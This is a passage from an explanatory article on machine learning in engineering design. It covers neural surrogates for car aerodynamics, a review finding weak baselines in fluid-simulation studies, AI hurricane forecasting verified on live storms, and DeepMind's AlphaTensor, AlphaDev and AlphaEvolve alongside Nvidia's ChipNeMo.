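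Narrower cells and smaller adders do not shorten verification, the longest stage of chip design. Dally called it the "long pole" in the schedule and said Nvidia was looking for ways to use AI to prove more quickly that its designs work. The company still has to emulate the designs and run experiments, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

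## 2020 to 2026: learned substitutes for physical simulation in other engineering

PrefixRL could test half a million adders because each test took about 35 seconds. Simulating the airflow around a new car body to find its drag can take hours. At ten hours each, half a million simulations would take one computer 570 years. Since about 2020, researchers have therefore trained many neural networks, called surrogate models, to predict a simulator's output in seconds or less. Published speedups of a thousand times are common, but many come from comparisons with a slow simulator or a needlessly accurate one.

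### Why simulation limits design

A car's drag depends on the pressure and friction of the air at every point on its surface. To calculate them, computational fluid dynamics (CFD) software divides the space around the car into small cells and solves the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion across them. Each simulation in DrivAerML, a public collection covering 500 variants of one car, uses about 160 million cells.

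The cells have to be small because moving air breaks up into swirls of many sizes, and the small ones affect the large ones. The range of sizes grows with the Reynolds number, which is speed × length / viscosity. According to *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (Kochkov and colleagues, 2021), the computation needed to simulate every swirl grows with the cube of this number, so a tenfold increase requires a thousand times as much computation. For the cars in DrivAerML, the Reynolds number is about 7 million. Engineers therefore use approximate formulas for the smallest swirls, but a run can still take hours.

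Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* that car designers evaluate hundreds of shapes before they settle on one. Even hundreds cover very few of the possible shapes. The cars in the DrivAerML dataset differ in 16 measurements, and testing every combination of just three values for each would take about 43 million simulations.

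### Training a surrogate and making it pay

A team that uses a surrogate usually works in four steps:

1. It picks a few hundred designs that cover the range of interest and simulates them all.
2. It trains a network on the results until its predictions come close to the simulator's.
3. It uses the network to evaluate thousands of new designs, often with a search program that proposes the next ones to try.
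4. It runs the full simulator on the best few. If the predictions were poor, it adds these results to the training data and trains again.

The last step matters because a search tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, just as a layout can score well on AlphaChip's proxy cost without being good. If the surrogate's drag predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2%, the design with the lowest predicted drag among 10,000 equally good ones will appear nearly 8% better than the rest.

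The training simulations can also cost more than the surrogate saves. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend that researchers report how many designs a surrogate must evaluate before it pays for itself. If a simulation takes t hours and the surrogate is s times as fast, the break-even number N satisfies

data + training + N × t/s = N × t, so N = (data + training) / (t × (1 − 1/s)).

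Suppose a simulation takes 10 hours and the surrogate takes 36 seconds, so s = 1,000. The team runs 400 training simulations, which take 4,000 hours of computing, and training the network takes another 100. Checking the ten best designs at the end adds 100 more. The surrogate breaks even at

4,200 / (10 × 0.999) ≈ 420 designs.

A team that wanted to try only 300 designs would do better to simulate them all. Trying 10,000 designs would take 100,000 hours with the simulator alone and 4,300 hours by the surrogate route, which is 23 times faster. An instantaneous surrogate would raise this only to 24 times, because nearly all of the 4,300 hours goes into simulations.

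These hours measure computing time rather than elapsed time. A company can run the training simulations in parallel, or before the designers need them, and may be able to reuse the surrogate for its next car. But t should be the time the simulator needs to match the surrogate's accuracy. If a coarser simulation is as accurate as the surrogate and takes one hour, the break-even point rises to about 4,240 designs.

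### Predicting the whole flow from a shape

Many surrogates predict the pressure at every point on the car's surface, and adding up the forces gives the drag. One kind, the graph network, works much like the network that processes netlists for AlphaChip, with points on the surface in place of macros. Each point starts with numbers for its position and the direction the surface faces there. After the last round, the network converts each point's updated numbers into a pressure and a friction force.

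Information travels only one link per round, but the air at the front of a car affects the air at the back, hundreds of links away. Some graph networks therefore add a coarser set of points with longer links between them.

A neural operator can connect distant points in a single step. The best known, the Fourier neural operator of 2020, breaks a field of values into waves. Take four points on a ring with the values 3, 1, −1 and 1. These are the sum of a constant 1 and a wave that rises and falls by 2. Suppose the network has learned to multiply the constant by 0.5 and the wave by 1.5. The new values are

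0.5 + 3, 0.5 + 0, 0.5 − 3 and 0.5 + 0, or 3.5, 0.5, −2.5 and 0.5.

Each multiplier acts on the whole field, so a change at one point can affect all the others. A real network has several such layers, keeps only the longer waves and does a separate calculation at each point to restore local detail. The multipliers apply to waves rather than grid points, so a network trained on a coarse grid can also run on a finer one.

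Fourier layers need a regular grid, which the surface of a car does not provide. GINO, a neural operator from 2023, uses a graph network to transfer the shape to a regular grid, applies the Fourier layers there, and uses another graph network to transfer the result back to the surface.

### Keeping the solver and learning a correction

Some researchers keep the simulator but run it on a coarse grid and train a network to make up for the lost detail. *Using Machine Learning to Augment Coarse-Grid Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (2020) applies this idea to a fluid moving by convection. After each step, the network estimates and corrects the error that the missing small swirls have caused in the large ones. It also fills in the small swirls before the simulator takes its next step.

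Kochkov and colleagues put the network inside the solver. A solver stores the average velocity in each cell, but to calculate how much fluid crosses from one cell to the next, it needs the velocity at the boundary between them. If the velocities in two neighbouring cells are 2 and 4, a simple solver might use the midpoint, 3, which is accurate when the flow changes smoothly. On a coarse grid, the flow may change sharply inside one of the cells, and the right value might be 2.2. The network calculates the weights for the average from the surrounding flow, in this case 0.9 and 0.1. The solver does everything else as before, so whatever leaves one cell still enters the next.

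With this help, a two-dimensional simulation was as accurate as an ordinary one on a grid 8 to 10 times finer in each direction. A grid 10 times coarser has a hundredth as many cells and can usually take time steps 10 times as long, so it needs a thousandth as many cell updates. Kochkov and colleagues reported speedups of 40 to 80 times, so each update must have taken about 12 times as long with the network.

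Later work on a more realistic flow found a smaller gain. *Improving CFD simulations by local machine-learned correction* (2023) tested a learned correction on flow through a channel. A corrected simulation on a coarse grid took about 300 seconds, while an uncorrected simulation of similar accuracy on a finer grid took about 1,000, so the correction gave a modest speedup of just over three times.

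### What the review of weak baselines found

McGreivy and Hakim, of Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, checked whether other studies had made such fair comparisons. They looked for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation of fluid motion and compared the method's speed with that of a standard numerical method. They went through the publications of 258 researchers and the articles that cited either of two well-known papers, one by Kochkov and colleagues. The search, which ended in April 2023, found 358 candidates, of which 82 met their criteria.

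Of the 82 articles, 76 reported that machine learning had won. McGreivy and Hakim tested each of these against two rules:

- The two methods must be equally accurate or take equal time. Suppose a simulation takes 1,000 seconds on a fine grid and 1 second on a coarse grid, where its error is 5%. A surrogate that also has a 5% error and takes 0.1 seconds is 10,000 times as fast as the fine simulation but only 10 times as fast as the coarse one.
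- The standard method must be an efficient one for that problem. Some numerical methods are hundreds of times faster than others on the same equation.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, and two more may have. The 14 that passed tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better standard methods, and the standard method beat the learned one in seven. The table gives five of the ten results. DeepONet is another kind of neural operator, and Burgers' equation is a simplified, one-dimensional model of fluid flow.

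| Learned method | Original result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Kochkov's solver, two-dimensional flow | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| DeepONet, flow at constant speed along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| DeepONet, Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
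| Learned solver, Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer values to compute | 2–4 times fewer |

The Fourier neural operator took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, but the solver used a much finer grid than it needed to match the network's accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim matched that accuracy with a grid of only 7 by 7 cells and a more elaborate calculation inside each cell. Their solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor and the neural operator ran on a graphics processor, so the gap in speed could be even smaller on equal hardware.

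They also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equations directly, are known to be much slower than standard solvers on problems like these. Only 8% of a sample of 60 articles about these networks mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles in which machine learning outperformed standard solvers.

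Before publishing, McGreivy and Hakim wrote to the researchers behind every article and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven replies agreed with the assessment, six disagreed and two supplied more information. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six of the 76 ratings and one of the ten repeated tests. There is little dispute about the most prominent case, Kochkov's solver. Some of the researchers who developed it later tested a similar solver against a better standard method, and the standard method was faster.

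That better method, called pseudo-spectral, also represents the flow as waves. It works very well in the empty square that Kochkov and colleagues simulated but is hard to use around a car. The review also left out weather forecasting and the approximate treatments of turbulence that engineers use for vehicles. The 79% figure therefore does not apply directly to industrial surrogates, though their developers can easily break the same rules.

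### Car aerodynamics in 2026

Nerrise and colleagues, at Siemens and Stanford University, tested five surrogates trained on 436 DrivAerML simulations. They measured the error in surface pressure relative to the size of the pressure, so a surrogate that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%. On variants of the DrivAerML car left out of training, GeoTransolver had an error of 3.7% and Transolver 4.2%. Both sort the surface points into groups with similar flow and calculate how the groups affect one another. The other three had errors between 19% and 28%.

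Surrogates of this kind make a prediction in milliseconds to seconds, while a simulation can take hours. Cutting a step from one hour to one second would be a step speedup of 3,600. But the baseline here is a highly accurate simulation. A faster, less accurate simulation might also get within 4%, so the speedup at equal accuracy is probably much lower.

The team then tested the surrogates on four other collections of simulations: one of production-style cars, one of SUVs, and two of the simplified blocks that aerodynamics researchers use as test shapes. The table shows the pressure errors of the two best surrogates. The last two columns show the results when GeoTransolver was also trained on ten simulations of the new vehicles.

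| Tested on | Transolver, unchanged | GeoTransolver, unchanged | GeoTransolver, fine-tuned on ten | GeoTransolver, trained only on those ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-style cars | 102% | 127% | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| SUVs | 73% | 85% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Ahmed blocks | 104% | 99% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| Windsor blocks | 79% | 74% | 24.4% | 17.3% |

On new kinds of vehicle, the unchanged surrogates did little better than predicting zero, and sometimes worse. Shape is only part of the reason, because GeoTransolver did worst on the production-style cars, whose shapes are closer to the DrivAerML car than the test blocks are. The simulations of the production-style cars also used a different wind speed and treatment of turbulence, and a surrogate trained on one simulator's results also learns that simulator's peculiarities.

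Fine-tuning helped, but GeoTransolver did better in all four cases when trained from scratch on the same ten simulations. Across all five surrogates, fine-tuning gave the better result in only 17 of 40 comparisons on pressure and friction. It also made the surrogates lose much of what they had learned before. After Transolver was fine-tuned on the production-style cars, its error on the original car rose from 4.2% to 35%.

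Nerrise and colleagues reduced this damage with GeoReplay, a method that mixes old simulations into the new training. At each step, it compares the changes to the network that would reduce error on the new vehicles with those that would reduce error on the old ones. It uses the old simulations only when the two roughly agree, and it favours simulations of vehicles shaped like the new ones. With GeoReplay, the error on the original car in the same example was 9.6%, and accuracy on the new cars did not suffer.

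A network trained on only ten simulations predicted the pressure on other variants of the same SUV to within 7%, which is encouraging for companies that design one vehicle at a time. If ten simulations were enough in the earlier example, the surrogate would break even after about 30 designs instead of 420. But a 7% error may be too large for choosing between two similar bodies, and accurate pressure predictions do not guarantee accurate drag predictions. Fine-tuning another surrogate, DoMINO, on the SUVs gave better pressure and friction predictions than training it from scratch, but nearly tripled its drag error.

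### Weather forecasting, where others keep the score

Traditional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Learned models are trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, and they repeat this step to forecast further ahead. Forecasters issue and check predictions every day, so these models get a much harder test than most surrogates do.

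Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that the laboratory published in *Nature* that August. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and from records of almost 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts of a hurricane's path and strength are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. DeepMind ran 1,000 scenarios for each storm in 2026, up from 50 in 2025.

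The comparison in *Nature* used storms from 2023 and 2024. Such a test can overstate a model's performance even when its developers are careful, because they already know what happened and may keep adjusting the model until it does well. Tom Andersson of DeepMind said in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) that the team had not been sure whether to believe its results until it saw the model perform on live storms.

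The US National Hurricane Center scores live forecasts. Every six hours it predicts where each storm will be at eight times over the next five days, and after the season it measures how far each prediction was from the storm's actual position. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how it allows for easy and difficult seasons:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

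The baseline is a simple program that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's two-day forecasts missed by 53 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning that their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which must have been about 190 nautical miles.

This scoring prevents most of the faults that McGreivy and Hakim found. The forecasts are recorded before anyone knows the outcome, so no developer can tune a model to it. The center compares all the models on the same set of forecasts, and it compares a new model with the best existing ones and with professional forecasters. It also publishes the scores of models that do badly. Cangialosi and Martinez, who did the scoring, also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper, but they had little room to favour the model because the forecasts and the storms' paths were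 both public.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model predicted storm paths slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecast and every other model from two to five days ahead. For storm strength, it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic, but specialised physics-based models did better beyond two days in the eastern Pacific. These results cover only one season, which has few storms, and exclude the first few in each ocean because the model was not yet available.

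The next season supported the result. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by 6 September 2026, five-day path forecasts from DeepMind's model were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. The official forecasters can consult the model before they issue their own forecast, which makes its lead more impressive. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest to the right place. The main European and American physics-based systems put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

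Forecasters still have reasons not to follow the AI model blindly. Its prediction can change sharply from one run to the next, as it did at first with Hurricane Lowell in September, and people planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. Wallace Hogsett, then a senior scientist at the National Hurricane Center, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that traditional models had done better on some storms in 2025. He recommended using both kinds of model because they make different errors.

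Learned weather models have an advantage over the car surrogates because their training data include real observations. A network trained only on simulations will usually copy the simulator's errors, but a learned weather model can become more accurate than the physics-based ones. Most learned models still train on and start from an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model, and they inherit any bias it contains. *WeatherNext 3*, a newer DeepMind system, also uses satellite images and weather station measurements directly.

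The European forecasting centre's learned model did about as well as DeepMind's at predicting storms' paths in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than simple averages from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models persistently underestimate how strong storms will be. The centre's correction cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but in the 2026 season it did not yet apply to the sets of scenarios that forecasters prefer.

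Extreme storms are especially difficult to forecast because the records contain so few of them. DeepMind improved its model's forecasts of storm strength by training it on the storm records as well as on general weather data. Running 1,000 scenarios also makes it more likely that at least one will show a sudden intensification. But more scenarios help only if the model can produce such a storm, and a warmer climate may bring storms stronger than any in its training data.

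## 2022 to 2025: searching for algorithms and adapting language models to engineering

A surrogate trained on one kind of car fails on another, and NVCell can lay out only standard cells. Such limits began to loosen between 2022 and 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, could search only for ways to multiply matrices. The same laboratory's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, used a general-purpose language model to improve a circuit, a data-centre scheduler and the best known answers to problems in mathematics. Between those two projects, Nvidia further trained a general language model on its own chip documents.

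### Multiplying matrices as a game

Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven but needs more additions. This saves time on large matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, and multiplying two big blocks takes far longer than adding them. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two 4×4 matrices with Strassen's method takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

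*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a game. For 2×2 matrices, let a₁ to a₄ be the entries of the first matrix, row by row, b₁ to b₄ those of the second, and c₁ to c₄ those of the result, so that c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. The board is a cube of 64 cells, one for each combination of an a, a b and a c. At the start, a cell holds 1 if the product of its a and b is a term in its c, as a₁b₁ is in c₁, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells start with a 1.

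On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and the entries of the result that will use it. The program subtracts the resulting products from the board, and the game ends when every cell is 0. The player loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest. A player who runs out of moves also loses points based on an estimate of how many more moves would be needed to clear the board.

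The simplest move, a₁ × b₁ for c₁, clears a single cell. Eight moves like it reproduce the usual method and score −8. Strassen's method includes this move:

(a₁ + a₄) × (b₁ + b₄), added to both c₁ and c₄

The move expands to four products in each of two entries, so it changes eight cells. Two of them fall from 1 to 0, as they should, but the other six fall from 0 to −1, leaving 12 non-zero cells instead of eight. The move looks like a mistake, but six more moves can clear the board, for a total score of −7.

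AlphaTensor therefore has to look ahead. It is a descendant of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. A neural network suggests promising moves and predicts the final score, and a search program explores what would follow from each move. Most of the interesting versions of the game offer more than a trillion possible moves per turn, compared with hundreds in Go. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to make, so Fawzi and colleagues helped the network learn by generating 5 million puzzles with known solutions. They made each one by choosing a random set of moves and adding them up to get the starting board. Training took a week.

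In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. These methods are correct for all inputs because AlphaTensor's search succeeds only when it finds an exact decomposition of the tensor that represents the matrix multiplication.

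Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, so the team also tried a reward that included the running time on a real chip. The French news site ActuIA reports that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones on an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2. These methods needed as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the additions suited the software that prepares code for those chips. A method tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Communications of the ACM called AlphaTensor's results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

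AlphaEvolve has since surpassed many of them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that it had improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the 49 that Strassen's method needs. This saves only 2%, but applying the method to blocks within blocks, five levels deep, saves 10%. The method is of little practical use for matrices of real numbers, since one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

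### Sorting

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to sorting. Their system, AlphaDev, builds a program by adding one low-level processor instruction per move, and its reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, reports that sorting in a standard library for the programming language C++ became up to 70% faster for short sequences but only about 1.7% faster for those with more than 250,000 items. The gain is smaller for long sequences because the library breaks them into ever smaller pieces, and the new routines handle only the smallest. Even a 1.7% gain is useful, though, because computers sort constantly.

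### ChipNeMo: teaching a language model one company's business

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev cannot process natural language, so they cannot help with much of a chip engineer's daily work, such as looking up how an internal tool works, writing short scripts or reading long threads about a bug. General chatbots could already help with such work in 2023, but they had not been trained on Nvidia's internal documents, which the company had reason not to send to an outside firm. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nvidia adapted LLaMA2, a family of general models that Meta had released for others to modify. The largest version has 70 billion adjustable weights.

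1. The team extended the model's vocabulary. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and LLaMA2 had 32,000 of them. Nvidia added about 9,000 for terms common in chip design, which shortened its documents by 1.6–3.3% as counted in tokens.
2. The model then practised predicting the next token on about 24 billion tokens of text, nine-tenths of it internal. Engineers had far more code than documentation, so the team used only part of the code and repeated the documentation.
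3. To turn the result into an assistant, the team trained it on 56,000 samples of public chat data and 1,430 questions and answers written by Nvidia's own experts.
4. For the chatbot, a separate search program finds eight relevant passages in the company's documents and adds them to the question. Nvidia trained this program on 3,000 examples from its own field.

The second step has to make only small adjustments to the model. When the team made them 60 times larger for the smallest model, its average score on chip questions fell from 50% to 26%. Further pre-training also has to come before chat tuning, because further pre-training of a LLaMA2 version that Meta had already tuned for chat ruined its ability to follow instructions.

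Step 2 took 20,500 GPU-hours for the largest model, or about a week on the Nvidia team's 128 GPUs. That was just over 1% of the 1.7 million GPU-hours Meta had used to train the original.

Liu and colleagues tested three uses. The first was answering designers' questions. They collected 88 questions from designers and had people rate the answers from 1 to 7. ChipNeMo scored 6.0 and beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with and without the retrieved passages. But the passages raised GPT-4's rating by 1.68 points and ChipNeMo's by only 0.56, so ChipNeMo's lead was 1.12 points smaller when both models had them.

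The second use was writing scripts for two design tools. One is used only inside Nvidia, and GPT-4 got almost nothing right on it, even with five attempts at each task, because it had no information about the tool's commands. ChipNeMo wrote more than 70% of the simple scripts correctly. It also did much better than GPT-4 on harder tasks, which Nvidia's engineers marked out of 10.

GPT-4 performed best in the third use, which was to summarise 30 long bug reports, once for engineers and once for managers, and recommend who should fix each bug. Liu and colleagues suggest that a good summary needs little specialist knowledge.

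They also gave the models multiple-choice questions and a public test of writing Verilog, a common language for RTL. The table shows the percentage each model got right. (GPT-4's Verilog score comes from an earlier study.)

| Test | LLaMA2, 70 billion | ChipNeMo, 70 billion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own designs | 52.3 | 76.6 | 58.4 |
| Bugs | 56.9 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Tool scripts | 64.9 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
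| General circuit design | 67.0 | 71.7 | 79.0 |
| Writing Verilog from people's descriptions | 30.8 | 27.6 | 43.5 |

The extra training helped most with facts that only Nvidia knew. The bigger model still did better on general circuit knowledge, and ChipNeMo was slightly worse than the model it was built from at writing Verilog from people's descriptions. None of these tests measured how much time the assistant saved engineers.

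Other groups soon adapted models in the same way. *ChipAlign* (2024) lists a model trained to operate design software and others that write scripts for OpenROAD, the free set of layout programs, and answer questions about it. To address the trouble Nvidia's model had following instructions, *ChipAlign* blends the weights of a chip-trained model with those of a model that follows instructions well.

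The case for this kind of training has probably weakened, because general models have improved greatly since GPT-4 and a company can include its documents in the prompt. *ORFS-agent*, from 2025, for example, uses a general model to tune layout software. Still, Nvidia was using ChipNeMo to help junior engineers in 2026, and the model that OpenAI and Synopsys are planning would be specialised. Secrecy remains a good reason to run a model in-house, though a company can do that with an open model without training it further.

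### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

ChipNeMo gives an answer and stops. AlphaEvolve lets a language model try thousands of times and keeps what works. An engineer starts by supplying a working program, marking the parts that may change, and writing an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

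1. It picks a program from its database to improve, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a request to the language model, with any background the engineer has provided.
3. The model proposes an edit, naming the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, on easy tests first so that a broken candidate wastes little time.
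5. The program and its scores go into the database, where promising ones can become the starting point for later edits.

NVCell's genetic algorithm has a similar cycle, but it makes its changes at random. A language model's edits are more likely to be sensible because it has been trained on a great deal of code. Novikov and colleagues used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, the faster Flash for many suggestions and the stronger Pro for occasional better ones. The database also keeps some programs that differ from the best ones, since a search that copies only its best program soon stops finding improvements.

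An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, worked on single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve can edit files hundreds of lines long and needs only thousands of suggestions, so it is practical to use as much as 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate.

AlphaTensor searched for matrix methods by playing a game, whereas AlphaEvolve found the new ones by rewriting a standard program for finding such methods. It changed how the program starts, how it measures error and how much randomness it uses. The version Novikov and colleagues display took 15 successive edits. Results on this problem got worse in every test where they removed part of AlphaEvolve, including when they used only a small language model or asked for edits to the original program instead of building on earlier successes.

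### Four jobs at Google

Novikov and colleagues also report four pieces of engineering, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

The first concerns Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns incoming jobs to machines. If a machine has run out of memory, its idle processors are stranded, because no further job can use them. AlphaEvolve rewrote the formula that ranks the available machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take and m the share of its free memory. The new score is

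−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the highest. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so m is only 0.125 and the score is −4.9. The job goes to A. On B, it would have used up half the processors and left 56 gigabytes of memory that later jobs might not be able to use.

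AlphaEvolve tested its formulas in a simulator on records of past jobs. The team then checked the best formula on newer records and introduced it across Google, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The formula had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced it. This is the best supported of the four results, because Google compared the formula with its previous one in real operation. The team had also considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but the formula worked better and engineers could read it.

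The second job was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. Large matrices do not fit in the chip's fast memory, so the kernel works on one block, or tile, at a time. To multiply two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns using tiles of 1,024 rows and columns, the chip has to fetch each number about eight times. Tiles of 2,048 rows and columns would halve the number of fetches but take four times the space. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and experts had written rules for choosing it.

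AlphaEvolve's rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rules did. Novikov and colleagues timed the candidates on real TPUs, so they scored them on actual running time rather than a proxy cost like AlphaChip's. They held back half of the matrix shapes for testing. The change shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of it. They report that the work took days instead of several months of engineering.

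The third result is the closest to chip design and the weakest. Google used AlphaEvolve to edit the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power, and AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. For example, if a circuit adds four numbers no larger than 15, the total cannot exceed 60, which fits in 6 bits, so a circuit with 8 bits for the total has two it doesn't need. TPU designers confirmed that the edited circuit still worked correctly, and Google included it in a coming chip. But the synthesis software had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip may be no smaller or more efficient than it would have been anyway. Google Cloud tells customers that AlphaEvolve accelerated the design of the next TPU, but Novikov and colleagues say only that the approach could shorten the work.

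For the fourth job, AlphaEvolve edited GPU code for attention, a central calculation in language models. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, had already optimised this code. AlphaEvolve's edits made the main part 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Random tests caught errors during the search, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

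### AlphaEvolve in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's update on the system's uses, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described it as a regular tool in designing the next TPUs. In the update, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. The update gave no figures for area or power and did not specify whether this was the circuit from 2025 or a new one.

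Other claims are more specific. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what a chip should discard when its fast memory is full, a job that had taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it cut the amount of extra data written to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Substrate, a semiconductor company, used it to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. As with the commercial tuning programs, the customers' results are hard to judge without knowing how good the old code was. In July, Google opened AlphaEvolve to everyone with a Google Cloud account, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026).

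The method also works outside Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems of the same kind: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. All nine were in mathematics and optimisation, so the results give little indication of how well it would work on a circuit.

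### No score, no search

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve all need a program that separates good answers from bad ones before they can start. AlphaTensor counts moves, AlphaDev tests and times its programs, and AlphaEvolve runs whatever evaluator the engineer has written. Novikov and colleagues call this requirement AlphaEvolve's main limitation, so they chose problems in mathematics and computing and left out work that needs manual experiments.

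People cannot easily replace the automated evaluator, as the example of bug summaries shows. Suppose a team used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that summarises bugs, and tested each version on Nvidia's 30 bugs. If a person took five minutes to rate each summary, rating one version would take two and a half hours, and rating 5,000 versions would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A second language model could rate the summaries instead. AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to judge qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, but its developers have not optimised it for relying on such judgements.

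Physical tests also slow the search. A team can evaluate many candidates in parallel, but each edit builds on the results of earlier ones. If an improvement takes 15 successive edits, as the matrix program did, and each test requires a chip that takes months to manufacture, the search would take years. Engineering that depends on prototypes, crash tests or new materials has the same problem. Engineers can use a simulator or a surrogate instead if it is accurate enough.

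An evaluator must also be hard to exploit, because a search through thousands of programs will find any gap in it. Google avoided much of this danger in two of AlphaEvolve's four tasks by limiting what the system could change. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the tiling rules do not affect the mathematics of the kernel, so a bad suggestion could make either slower but not wrong. People checked the final versions of the circuit and the attention code, where an edit could introduce an error.

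Writing the evaluator can take a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Google's claim that days of searching replaced months of engineering may leave out some of this preparation. A team that already has a good simulator or a set of tests, as chip designers usually do, has much less to prepare.

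### Is AlphaEvolve narrow?

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are clearly narrow systems. ChipNeMo is not narrow, despite its specialised training, because it kept the general knowledge of the model Nvidia started from. On a public exam covering dozens of subjects, its largest version scored 69.4%, slightly more than the original model's 68.6%.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. In any one run it behaves much like PrefixRL, the Nvidia program that designs adders. It can edit only the marked lines, and the evaluator rejects any change that doesn't raise the score. Its output may be a formula of a few lines that contains no AI and that an engineer can read before using. Someone who cares mainly about what a system can do in a given job could reasonably call AlphaEvolve narrow.

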